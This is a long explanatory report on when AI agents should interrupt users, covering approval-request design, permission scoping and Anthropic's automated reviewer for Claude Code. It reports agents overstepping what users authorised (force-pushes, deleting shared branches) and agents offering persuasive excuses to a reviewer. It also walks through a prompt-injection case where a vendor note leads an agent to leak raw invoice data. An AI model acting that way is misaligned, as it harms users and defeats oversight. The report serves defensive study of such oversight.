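This problem is older than language models. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

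Horvitz gave each option two values, one for a user who wants the help and one for a user who doesn't. An option's *expected utility* is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is. Doing nothing is best when the probability that the user wants help is low, and acting is best when it is high. Asking is usually best in between, because an unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted action, but a user who wants the action would rather not be asked first. The program therefore needs only two thresholds, which shift with the situation. Unwanted help is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability before it acts. It can accept a lower one when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse.

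An assistant that requests approval also has to consider whether the user will notice a bad action. Four quantities are enough for a simple rule:

- *p* is the probability that the user wants the action.
- *L* is the loss if the assistant takes the action and the user didn't want it.
- *d* is the probability that the user, when asked, catches an unwanted action and refuses it.
- *c* is the cost of the interruption.

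Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Asking costs *c* and still leaves the unwanted actions that the user fails to catch, for a total of *c* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p*) × *L*. Asking is therefore better when

*d* × *L* × (1 − *p*) > *c*

This calculation assumes that the user always approves actions they want. Suppose an unwanted action would cost 20 euros and an interruption costs the equivalent of 0.20 euros. If the user catches every bad action (*d* = 1), the assistant should ask whenever *p*, the chance that the user wants the action, is below 0.99. If the user catches only 13.6% of bad actions, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the assistant should ask only when *p* is below about 0.93. An action with a 95% chance of being wanted is equally risky for both users, but the assistant should ask only the user who catches every bad action.

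Asking an inattentive user may barely reduce the risk, even when it is worthwhile. The table shows the expected cost of each option for an action that the user wants with probability 0.9 and that is worth 1 euro to them if they want it.

| Option | Expected cost in euros |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2.00 |
| Ask a user who catches every unwanted action | 0.20 |
| Ask a user who catches 13.6% of them | 1.93 |
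| Do nothing | 0.90 |

For the inattentive user, the best choice is to leave the action out. The rule can't select this option because it compares only asking and acting. If the possible loss were 2,000 euros, the assistant following the rule would ask the inattentive user even at *p* = 0.999, but 86% of the expected loss would remain after the question. A risky action therefore needs a safeguard that works when the user isn't paying attention, such as a fixed limit or a separate reviewer.

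The rule also treats each question in isolation. If every request makes the user a little less attentive, a trivial question takes a few seconds and lowers *d* for the serious question that comes later. Someone also has to estimate *p*. The agent that tried to delete shared branches presumably thought the user wanted them deleted, so a rule based on its own confidence might not have made it ask.

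Some questions are useless no matter how attentive the user is. *Value of Information* (2026) has the agent compare its expected performance with and without the answer, and ask only if the gain outweighs the burden of communicating. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question has no informational value if the answer cannot change what the agent believes, what it is authorised to do, or how good its options are. A question can therefore be worth asking even when the assistant is nearly sure the user will say yes, because predicting the user's approval does not authorise the assistant to act.

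### Checkpoints in a long task

Horvitz's analysis covers one decision at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows, so designers also have to decide how much the assistant should do before the user looks at it. A *checkpoint* is a point where the assistant stops so that the user can check the work so far.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use commercial agents on five tasks each. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. Most dealt with errors in the same way:

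1. Confirm. The user compares the result with what they expected.
2. Diagnose. If something looks wrong, the user goes back and reads through the steps to find the first error.
3. Correct. The user tells the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo. The agent repeats the work from the wrong step onwards.

Frequent checkpoints increase the time spent confirming, while infrequent ones increase the time spent diagnosing and redoing. Zhou and colleagues look for the schedule with the lowest expected total. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is then

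T(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + P(steps *i*+1 to *j* are all right) × B(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*, of P(*m* is the first wrong step) × [diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + B(*m*−1)]

B(*i*) is the smallest value of T(*i*, *j*) over all *j*, which is the expected time under the best schedule from step *i* onwards. After the last step, B is zero. The final term is B(*m*−1) because finding the first error at step *m* shows that all the steps before it were right.

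Their example has five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming takes one unit of time, as does diagnosing or redoing each step. Correction time drops out, since the user has to correct every error whenever it comes to light. The calculation starts from the end:

- If the user has verified step 4, only step 5 and a final check remain. B(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + B(4)), which gives 1.53.
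- If the user has verified step 3, the next check can come after step 4 or step 5. Checking after step 4 gives an expected time of 2.96, and waiting until step 5 gives 2.39, so it is better to wait.

The program then works backwards through the earlier steps in the same way. In the schedule that Zhou and colleagues print, a user who has verified step 1 next checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. Solving the printed equation by hand gives a sparser schedule, with checks only after steps 2 and 5. In both schedules, the checks are closer together at the start, where the agent is least reliable.

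Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Of the participants, 81% preferred the checkpoints and 77% disagreed that they disrupted their work.

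Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The study's design probably favoured checkpoints, because each participant had six trials with an error and only one without. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and in those runs extra checks only add time.

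The model has other limits:

- It minimises time, so it treats a wrong item in a shopping basket and a leaked passport alike if they take equally long to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.
- It assumes that each step is clearly right or wrong. One agent in the first study chose a slightly dearer hotel with better transport links, and participants could not say whether that was an error.
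- It assumes that users find every error at a checkpoint, which amounts to setting *d* to 1. In 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error.

The agent success rates in the paper, around 30% on tests with many steps, are from 2025 or earlier and are now outdated. The method still works with newer figures, but the schedules of checks change a great deal. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end when it got 99% right.

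If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without an error in only about 61% of runs (0.99 to the 50th power). At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 95%. Small gains in reliability can therefore remove most of the need for routine checks. An irreversible action still needs a check beforehand, because about one run in 20 would contain an error and a check at the end would come too late to prevent the harm.

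### Can assistants tell when to ask?

Checkpoints scheduled in advance cannot cover every gap in the user's instructions, so the assistant also has to notice when it lacks something it needs. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval for an action in 11%. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but notes that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly.

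A researcher has to know what information a task lacks to judge whether an agent asks the right questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A database request might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question concerned one of the gaps.

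The score is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolved) and precision (the share of its questions that were relevant), or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either one is low. An agent that resolves four gaps out of five by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

The four models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries when they had all the information. When they had to find the gaps in the information and ask about them, they solved 5% to 39%. On programming tasks the rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The test is severe, because a model fails a task if it misses a single gap, and newer models have replaced all four. But the models often failed because they didn't ask. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing,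 whereas Claude often recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

An assistant cannot avoid the problem by asking everything at the start, because many gaps become visible only once the work is under way. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks while working, but only 11% when it could read the request but not explore the database.

Other questions lose their value if the assistant waits. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points during the work. In one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded 40% of the time, again counting the best of three tries. Agents that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time. This fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through,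 and by 70% the information no longer helped. Learning a missing input, such as which data source to use, still helped somewhat until about halfway. Agents that received it near the end did worse than those that never received it (25% against 33%). Some of these groups were very small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Agents timed their questions poorly when they could choose when to ask. In 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked something in 52%, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the flight example, the assistant should ask at once whether the traveller still needs to reach the meeting, since the answer determines which tickets to look for. It can ask about the refund only when the airline offers one.

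### Training assistants to ask

Training can improve an assistant's judgement about when to ask. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap in its information and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about recognising missing information.

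In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) scored the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. The model gained 0.3 points if it asked about an ambiguous request, and lost 0.3 if it didn't ask or if it asked about a clear request. To score a question, they used a fixed copy of the model to estimate the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The more the reply raised that probability, the higher the question scored.

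On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Instructions alone worked badly. A model told to ask first always asked, and one told to choose for itself asked about 41% of clear requests but only 33% of ambiguous ones.

In ordinary use, even the trained model would ask many needless questions. Only 16% of the requests in that dataset are ambiguous, and at that rate about six in ten of the model's questions would be about requests that were already clear. Training can also leave a model asking too few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), trained models asked much more useful questions, but if allowed to choose when to stop, they stopped before recovering all the missing details.

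### The cost of asking too much

The best recent evidence on excessive questions comes from Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They gave eight models customer-service and shopping tasks in which a simulated user revealed preferences only when asked. They limited the number of questions and penalized each one, more heavily if it was hard to read or not worth asking. Requests that the service's rules required, such as confirming the user's identity, did not count.

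| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

A few questions thus provided most of the benefit, but limiting them still lowered performance. The agents kept 86% to 94% of their overall task score, which is higher than the figures in the last column because they could earn much of that score without asking anything. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%, so a hard limit worked much better than an instruction.

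The number of questions a model asked was a poor guide to how useful they were. On telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and scored 31.9 points higher, out of 100, than it did without asking, while the much older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and scored 5.5 points higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models that ask best should be allowed more questions.

Needless questions seem to tire people more than long ones. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Judgments of the questions' worth predicted which conversation the annotators found more tiring in about 74% of cases, while their word count predicted it in 57%, not much better than chance. The annotators were reading conversations with simulated users, though, and people who have to answer the questions themselves may react differently.

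Requiring every agent to ask a question does not help much either. When *PersonaCUABench* (2026) forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task, the agent took more steps without clearly completing more of the work. In the largest group of tasks, the average number of steps rose from 37 to 50 and the completion score fell from 0.58 to 0.55, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Instead of asking a question or guessing silently, an assistant can often state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies this as a separate way for research agents to respond to vague requests. Stating the assumption suits work that the user can easily change, such as a report that assumes "this year" means the calendar year. It doesn't protect a user who learns of the assumption from the same message that says their hotel room has been cancelled.

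### Interrupting at a good moment

How much a question disrupts the user also depends on what they are doing when it arrives. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers interrupted on screen took 10 to 15 minutes to recover if they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were working on architecture or security. Because recovery can take this long, many questions worth asking between tasks are not worth asking during one.

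People seem to mind interruptions least when they have just finished something. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) recorded 229 occasions over five days on which an AI tool approached programmers unprompted. The programmers were most receptive after committing a change (saving a finished piece of work to the project's history) and often found interruptions during focused work intrusive. One programmer interviewed for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) found interruptions especially disruptive while still working out what a change should be, and another said they were not necessarily a problem once it was clear how to proceed.

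LookOut already made some allowance for this. Horvitz measured how long people read an email before opening the calendar, found that they took longer over longer messages up to a point, and had the program delay its offer accordingly. A modern assistant usually has less evidence of what the user is doing. The programmers in these studies were working in the same software as the AI tool, but someone who delegates a task may be in a meeting or asleep when a question comes up. A natural break in the assistant's work may therefore be a bad time to interrupt the user.

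The assistant can reduce the time it spends waiting for the user by asking before it needs the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent that can submit a question, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. In this model, an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking sooner, because the user has time to respond before the work stalls.

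The model also covers a person who supervises several agents at once. The best question to answer first then depends on all the others waiting, so agents that each rank only their own questions cannot find the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay the other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it does not account for errors in hurried answers.

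For the cancelled flight, the assistant could place the free 24-hour hold on tomorrow's seat and send one question: "The earliest seat gets you there after your meeting. Would you still travel?" It could keep looking for night trains while it waited for an answer. If the client then wrote to postpone the meeting, the assistant could withdraw the question before the user reached the front of the queue.

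## What an approval request should show

A well-timed approval request still fails if it omits information the user needs to make the decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compared the requests of commercial agents as of April 2026. By default, Manus showed little more than "Allow this action?", as did ChatGPT when it called outside services. Claude Code showed the raw command, or the changed lines for file edits. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, explained the risk when it asked for wider permissions. Most of these requests describe only the next step, and a user can understand that step and still approve something they had forbidden.

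### How a permitted step can break the user's rule

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. While doing this, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, which lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to use email, and the file name is unremarkable, so even a careful user would probably approve the request and send the auditor the raw data.

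The quick checks that Salerno and colleagues found, of the named file or the command, would not help, because both look fine here. Hossain and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of violation:

- A reviewer can recognise a *local violation* from the proposed action itself, such as a transfer to a recipient the user has ruled out.
- A reviewer can recognise a *cumulative violation* only by relating the action to earlier steps, such as the copying of the invoice rows.

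Putting the recipient in bold in an approval request would help users catch a violation within a single action, but not one that arises from several actions together. Showing every earlier step would give users the evidence they need, but they would have to work out which of perhaps a dozen steps mattered.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that does this work for the user. It has six steps:

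1. **Record the actual actions.** A recorder that the agent cannot alter stores each tool call with its real inputs and effects. It ignores the agent's own account of what it did.
2. **Track what each file came from.** When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind file *z*, a new file made from *z*₁ to *z*ₖ has at least the sources *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).
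3. **Project the effect of the pending action.** Sending report.csv would transfer a file derived from raw invoice rows to the auditor.
4. **Compare that effect with the user's rule.** The result is "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".
5. **Show the user the evidence.** The screen has the user's original restriction, word for word, next to the exact tool, file and recipient. One statement above the buttons explains that the agent built the attachment from raw rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind this statement.
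6. **Tie the answer to that action.** If the inputs change after the user approves, the software checks again.

The second step is deliberately cautious, so a file inherits a source even if the agent copied nothing from it. But sources alone are not enough in the invoice case, because legitimate totals also come from the raw rows. The software must also determine whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

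The screen describes the effect but does not show the result of the fourth step, so the user decides whether the effect breaks the restriction.

The ledger returns "unknown" when its record of a file's history is incomplete. Treating a gap as "allowed" could let a violation through just because a tool didn't log its actions, while treating it as a "violation" would flag the agent without evidence, add to the false alarms and block useful work. When Hossain and colleagues removed some of the records and blocked every unknown case, agents completed 76.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 83% to 88% when the records were complete. They suggest passing unknown cases to the user with a statement of what is missing.

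### Does the ledger improve decisions?

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person answered 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rule, for 960 decisions in all. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means the task was more demanding.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload |
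|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action, with its inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Exact action, user's rule and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures only the effect of organising those facts. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for factors such as task type and length, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the ledger may not have reduced them at all. There is somewhat better evidence that it saved time,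 about five seconds per decision, though the interval for that estimate only just excludes zero.

The ledger also failed in some of the cases it was meant for. Its users still approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 29 of 80 for users of the log. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

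Better requests have drawbacks that are easy to miss in an experiment where half the requests are harmful. Suppose that only 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and people behave as they did in the study. Compared with the short description, the ledger would stop about three more harmful requests, but users would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. This tradeoff could be worthwhile for sending a passport, but not for searching an inbox. The estimate probably overstates the ledger's benefit, because people who rarely see a harmful request are likely to read less carefully.

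The volunteers also saw only correct statements, whereas a real product would have to generate them. On scripted test cases, the software behind the ledger flagged 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative violations. With incomplete records, it flagged only 51 of the 80. Without the user's own restriction, it flagged only 30 and raised three times as many false alarms.

When the software misses a connection, the user may see a tidy summary that omits the crucial fact, which could mislead them more than a messy log would. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger but have not yet tested whether people notice wrong or incomplete summaries.

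### Choosing how far a permission extends

An approval can also become a standing permission. If a user chooses "always allow" when an assistant asks to email a brochure, many products then allow every later email, regardless of the attachment or recipient.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, a program that sits between the assistant and its tools and offers narrower choices. For the brochure, the user can choose which files the assistant may attach and who may receive them. ConLeash then reuses the answer:

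1. It describes each new tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete.
2. It compares this description with the permissions the user has already given. A permission covers the call only if all four parts fall within it.
3. If a permission covers the call, the call runs without a question. Otherwise, ConLeash asks again and offers a few options, from narrow to broad.
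4. It saves a lasting permission as a new rule.

If the user lets the assistant search a project's sales folder, the assistant can search that folder again without asking, but it asks again before searching the user's whole home folder. It also asks before deleting a file in the sales folder, because the user agreed only to reading.

Users can also set bans that no permission overrides, such as "never send files outside the project folder to external recipients". These bans can stop some violations that build up over several actions. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the assistant finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive. ConLeash applies the file's "sensitive" label to the archive too and blocks the email.

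Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 16 people, who each did three tasks with it and three with ordinary "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls needed no new question because an earlier answer covered them. People chose "always allow" for 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. They seem to have been more willing to give a lasting permission when they could limit it. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and participants were more confident when using it that later actions would stay within what they intended.

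However, the paper does not report how often participants refused the actions that went too far. The study therefore shows that people liked and used limited permissions, but not that they made safer decisions. In a second test, on recordings of 50 real work sessions, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded an earlier permission. Li and colleagues used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted, which favours their system.

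ConLeash uses a language model to describe each call, which took 4.7 seconds on average. If the description is wrong, ConLeash may fail to ask the user for approval when it should. It also cannot express time limits such as "allow for today", so a traveller cannot set a permission to expire when the trip ends.

Refusals need a scope too. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. For example, a user could stop the assistant from reading a password file, or forbid it from doing anything that requires the password.

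### Offering options instead of a finished choice

A request can be accurate and limited in scope but still hide the alternatives. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people oversee an agent on manipulative websites. They built 16 test sites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a false claim of urgency. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. Participants could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

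People avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing Operator than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. For example, 80% of those overseeing Operator avoided the pre-ticked box, compared with 33% of those working alone, but only 25% avoided a site that made registration look compulsory, compared with 40%. Each figure comes from about 11 people, so small differences mean little.

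Much of the improvement came from participants being cautious rather than recognizing manipulation. They often skipped a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They noticed manipulation less often when overseeing Operator, answering "no" when asked about it in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone.

In an earlier test without participants, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five tasks. Overseers did worst in those same five tasks, avoiding the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time. So an agent can ask at the right moment and still get a bad answer, because the person doesn't see the problem either.

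Operator's display showed its plan as text in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

Operator asked before placing an order, but it had already chosen the product. The user could judge whether that product was acceptable, but not whether they would have preferred another. This helps explain why participants wanted options. They were happy to let an agent fill in forms and find settings, but wanted to decide for themselves when money was involved or several choices were reasonable. One asked for the top three options. Tang and colleagues did not test such a list, and its usefulness would depend on the assistant choosing the candidates well, since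 a user cannot pick an option the assistant left out.

### Rewriting the passport request

In the cancelled-flight example, the assistant buys a ticket, gives up the free rebooking and only then asks, "The travel agent needs your passport details to issue the ticket. Shall I send them?" Suppose that the user has already said they still want to travel, even if they miss the meeting. A better request, with invented details, might look like this:

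> **Buy a ticket from Norvik Travel and email it your passport number?**
>
> You wrote: "my flight was cancelled, sort out the trip". You did not mention sharing your passport.
>
> Norvik has a seat tomorrow at 14:10 for 380 euros. To issue the ticket, it needs your name, passport number and expiry date. The assistant would email these to bookings@norvik.example, without the passport scan.
>
> **Nobody can take these details back once Norvik has them.** The airline lists Norvik and this address as an authorised seller. Unknown: how long Norvik keeps passport data.
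>
> - Buy the ticket and send the details, for this booking only
> - Use the airline's free rebooking and arrive a day later
> - Do neither, but keep looking
> - Never send my passport details to a travel agent

Each change has a reason:

- **The request comes before the purchase.** The user can still refuse without losing money or the free rebooking, so the choice is more voluntary.
- **It combines the purchase and the email.** A user who approved the ticket separately would not know that it also meant sharing passport data.
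- **It quotes the user and points out what they did not ask for.** A clear description is not always enough, since participants in the experiment by Yan often approved overeager actions that the requests described plainly.
- **It lists the exact data and the address.** This removes the ambiguity of "passport details". The software should copy the information from the pending tool call, and ask again if anything changes.
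- **It warns that the disclosure is permanent.** Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can reverse an action, and giving stronger warnings when they cannot.
- **It separates what the assistant has checked from what it does not know.** The assistant has verified the agency before asking. It reports the missing information about data storage as a gap, without implying that Norvik is either safe or suspicious.
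- **It includes another way to travel.** The user can weigh arriving a day earlier against paying 380 euros and sharing the passport number.
- **It gives both agreement and refusal a scope.** Agreement covers one booking. A user who dislikes this offer can tell the assistant to keep looking, while one who objects to sharing the passport with any travel agent can rule that out for good.

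## Automated review of actions in place of the user

Even a request as detailed as the one for the passport protects users only if they read it, so some products leave most approval decisions to an automated reviewer. The best documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic described its design in March 2026 and has revised it several times since.

### One action, step by step

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up the pull request", meaning a set of proposed changes that colleagues will look over. Claude tidies some files and then tries to *force-push* them. This overwrites the copy on the shared server and can erase a colleague's work. Anthropic's March post and its current documentation together describe what happens next:

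1. The software applies the programmer's own rules. It blocks the force-push if a rule forbids it, and asks the programmer if a rule requires that. A narrow rule that allows the action usually settles the matter too. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
2. The software lets certain kinds of action through without review, mainly reading files and editing files in the project folder. Programmers can inspect and reverse such edits later. A force-push does not qualify.
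3. The reviewer makes a fast check. It answers with a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass.
4. If the fast check flags the action, the reviewer examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the slower check also goes against the force-push, it does not run. Claude receives the refusal and a reason, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. It could, for example, put the changes on a new branch.
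6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer.

The programmer also gets a notification of each ordinary block and can tell Claude to retry the action. If the reviewer does not return a usable verdict, the software blocks the action.

Two details have changed since March. A run with nobody present used to end when it reached the limit on blocked actions, but now it continues without the action that was blocked. The reason Claude receives is now usually just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which covers sending private data to outsiders.

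### How the reviewer judges what the user authorised

The force-push would be fine if the programmer had asked for it, so the reviewer has to work out what the programmer consented to. Anthropic instructs it to read that consent narrowly. It must treat anything the assistant chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

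The reviewer's rules have a fixed order of priority, described in Anthropic's configuration guide. *Hard* rules, including the built-in one against leaking data, apply no matter what the user says. *Soft* rules cover destructive actions such as force-pushing, and a listed exception or an explicit request from the user can override them.

The request has to be quite specific to authorise an action. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" is too broad, and "you can force-push" leaves out which branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the reviewer would block a second force-push unless the user had said the permission was ongoing.

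Users can also restrict the assistant in conversation. If the programmer writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow until the programmer lifts the ban in a later message. The assistant cannot lift it by concluding that some condition has been met. Because the ban isn't stored as a rule, the reviewer has to find it by rereading the conversation. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, so the ban can disappear partway through a long task. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs certainty.

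### Why the reviewer does not read the assistant's explanations

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the assistant's tool calls other than simple lookups. The software removes what the assistant wrote about those calls and nearly everything the tools returned.

The system removes the assistant's text from what the reviewer sees because an agent trying to finish a task can produce a persuasive excuse. For example, it might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, and the reviewer might accept this. The system also removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate program scans those results for planted instructions and warns the assistant about anything suspicious.

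Anthropic tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the assistant's text and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because it had more to read and the assistant's framing affected its decision. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

But such a reviewer sometimes lacks facts it needs. If an assistant cancels a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the assistant looked up the job's name or invented it. In the cancelled-flight example, the reviewer would see the assistant accept the refund, but not the airline's message explaining that accepting it gives up the free rebooking.

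The main agent's instructions to a subagent appear where the user's message would normally be, so any task looks as though the user had authorised it. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, as well as the subagent's individual actions and its finished work.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

A *false positive* is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a *false negative* is a dangerous action that it allows. In March, Anthropic measured both, with and without the slower check:

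| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check examines only what the fast check has flagged. It can release an action but never add a block, so it can only lower the first column and raise the other two. Over 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts needless blocks from about 850 to about 40, but the reviewer then misses about 9 of the 52 overeager actions instead of 3 or 4.

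The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also find harder to catch.

Overeager actions are rare, so most blocks can be mistakes even if the reviewer seldom blocks harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, 10,000 actions include ten of them. The reviewer would stop about eight and would also block about 40 harmless actions, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. If every block interrupted the user, users would soon learn to override them. Sending the block back to the assistant avoids this, because after a mistaken block the assistant usually only has to try again.

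In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It found something that looked like approval, such as a request to "clean up the PR" or an earlier "yes" to a similar action, and did not check whether this covered the damage the new action could do, which is hard even for people to settle. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

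These figures describe an older version, whose default reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has given the reviewer more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is being sent somewhere public. Anthropic's August announcement includes no new figure for real overeager actions. Outside testers have found dangerous actions that auto mode allowed. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on the testers' deliberately difficult cases fell from 12% to 7%.

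### Harm in real sessions

An automated reviewer can miss 17% of overeager actions and still be safer than the user it replaces. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did. Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from ordinary work in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to share it for training and analysis.

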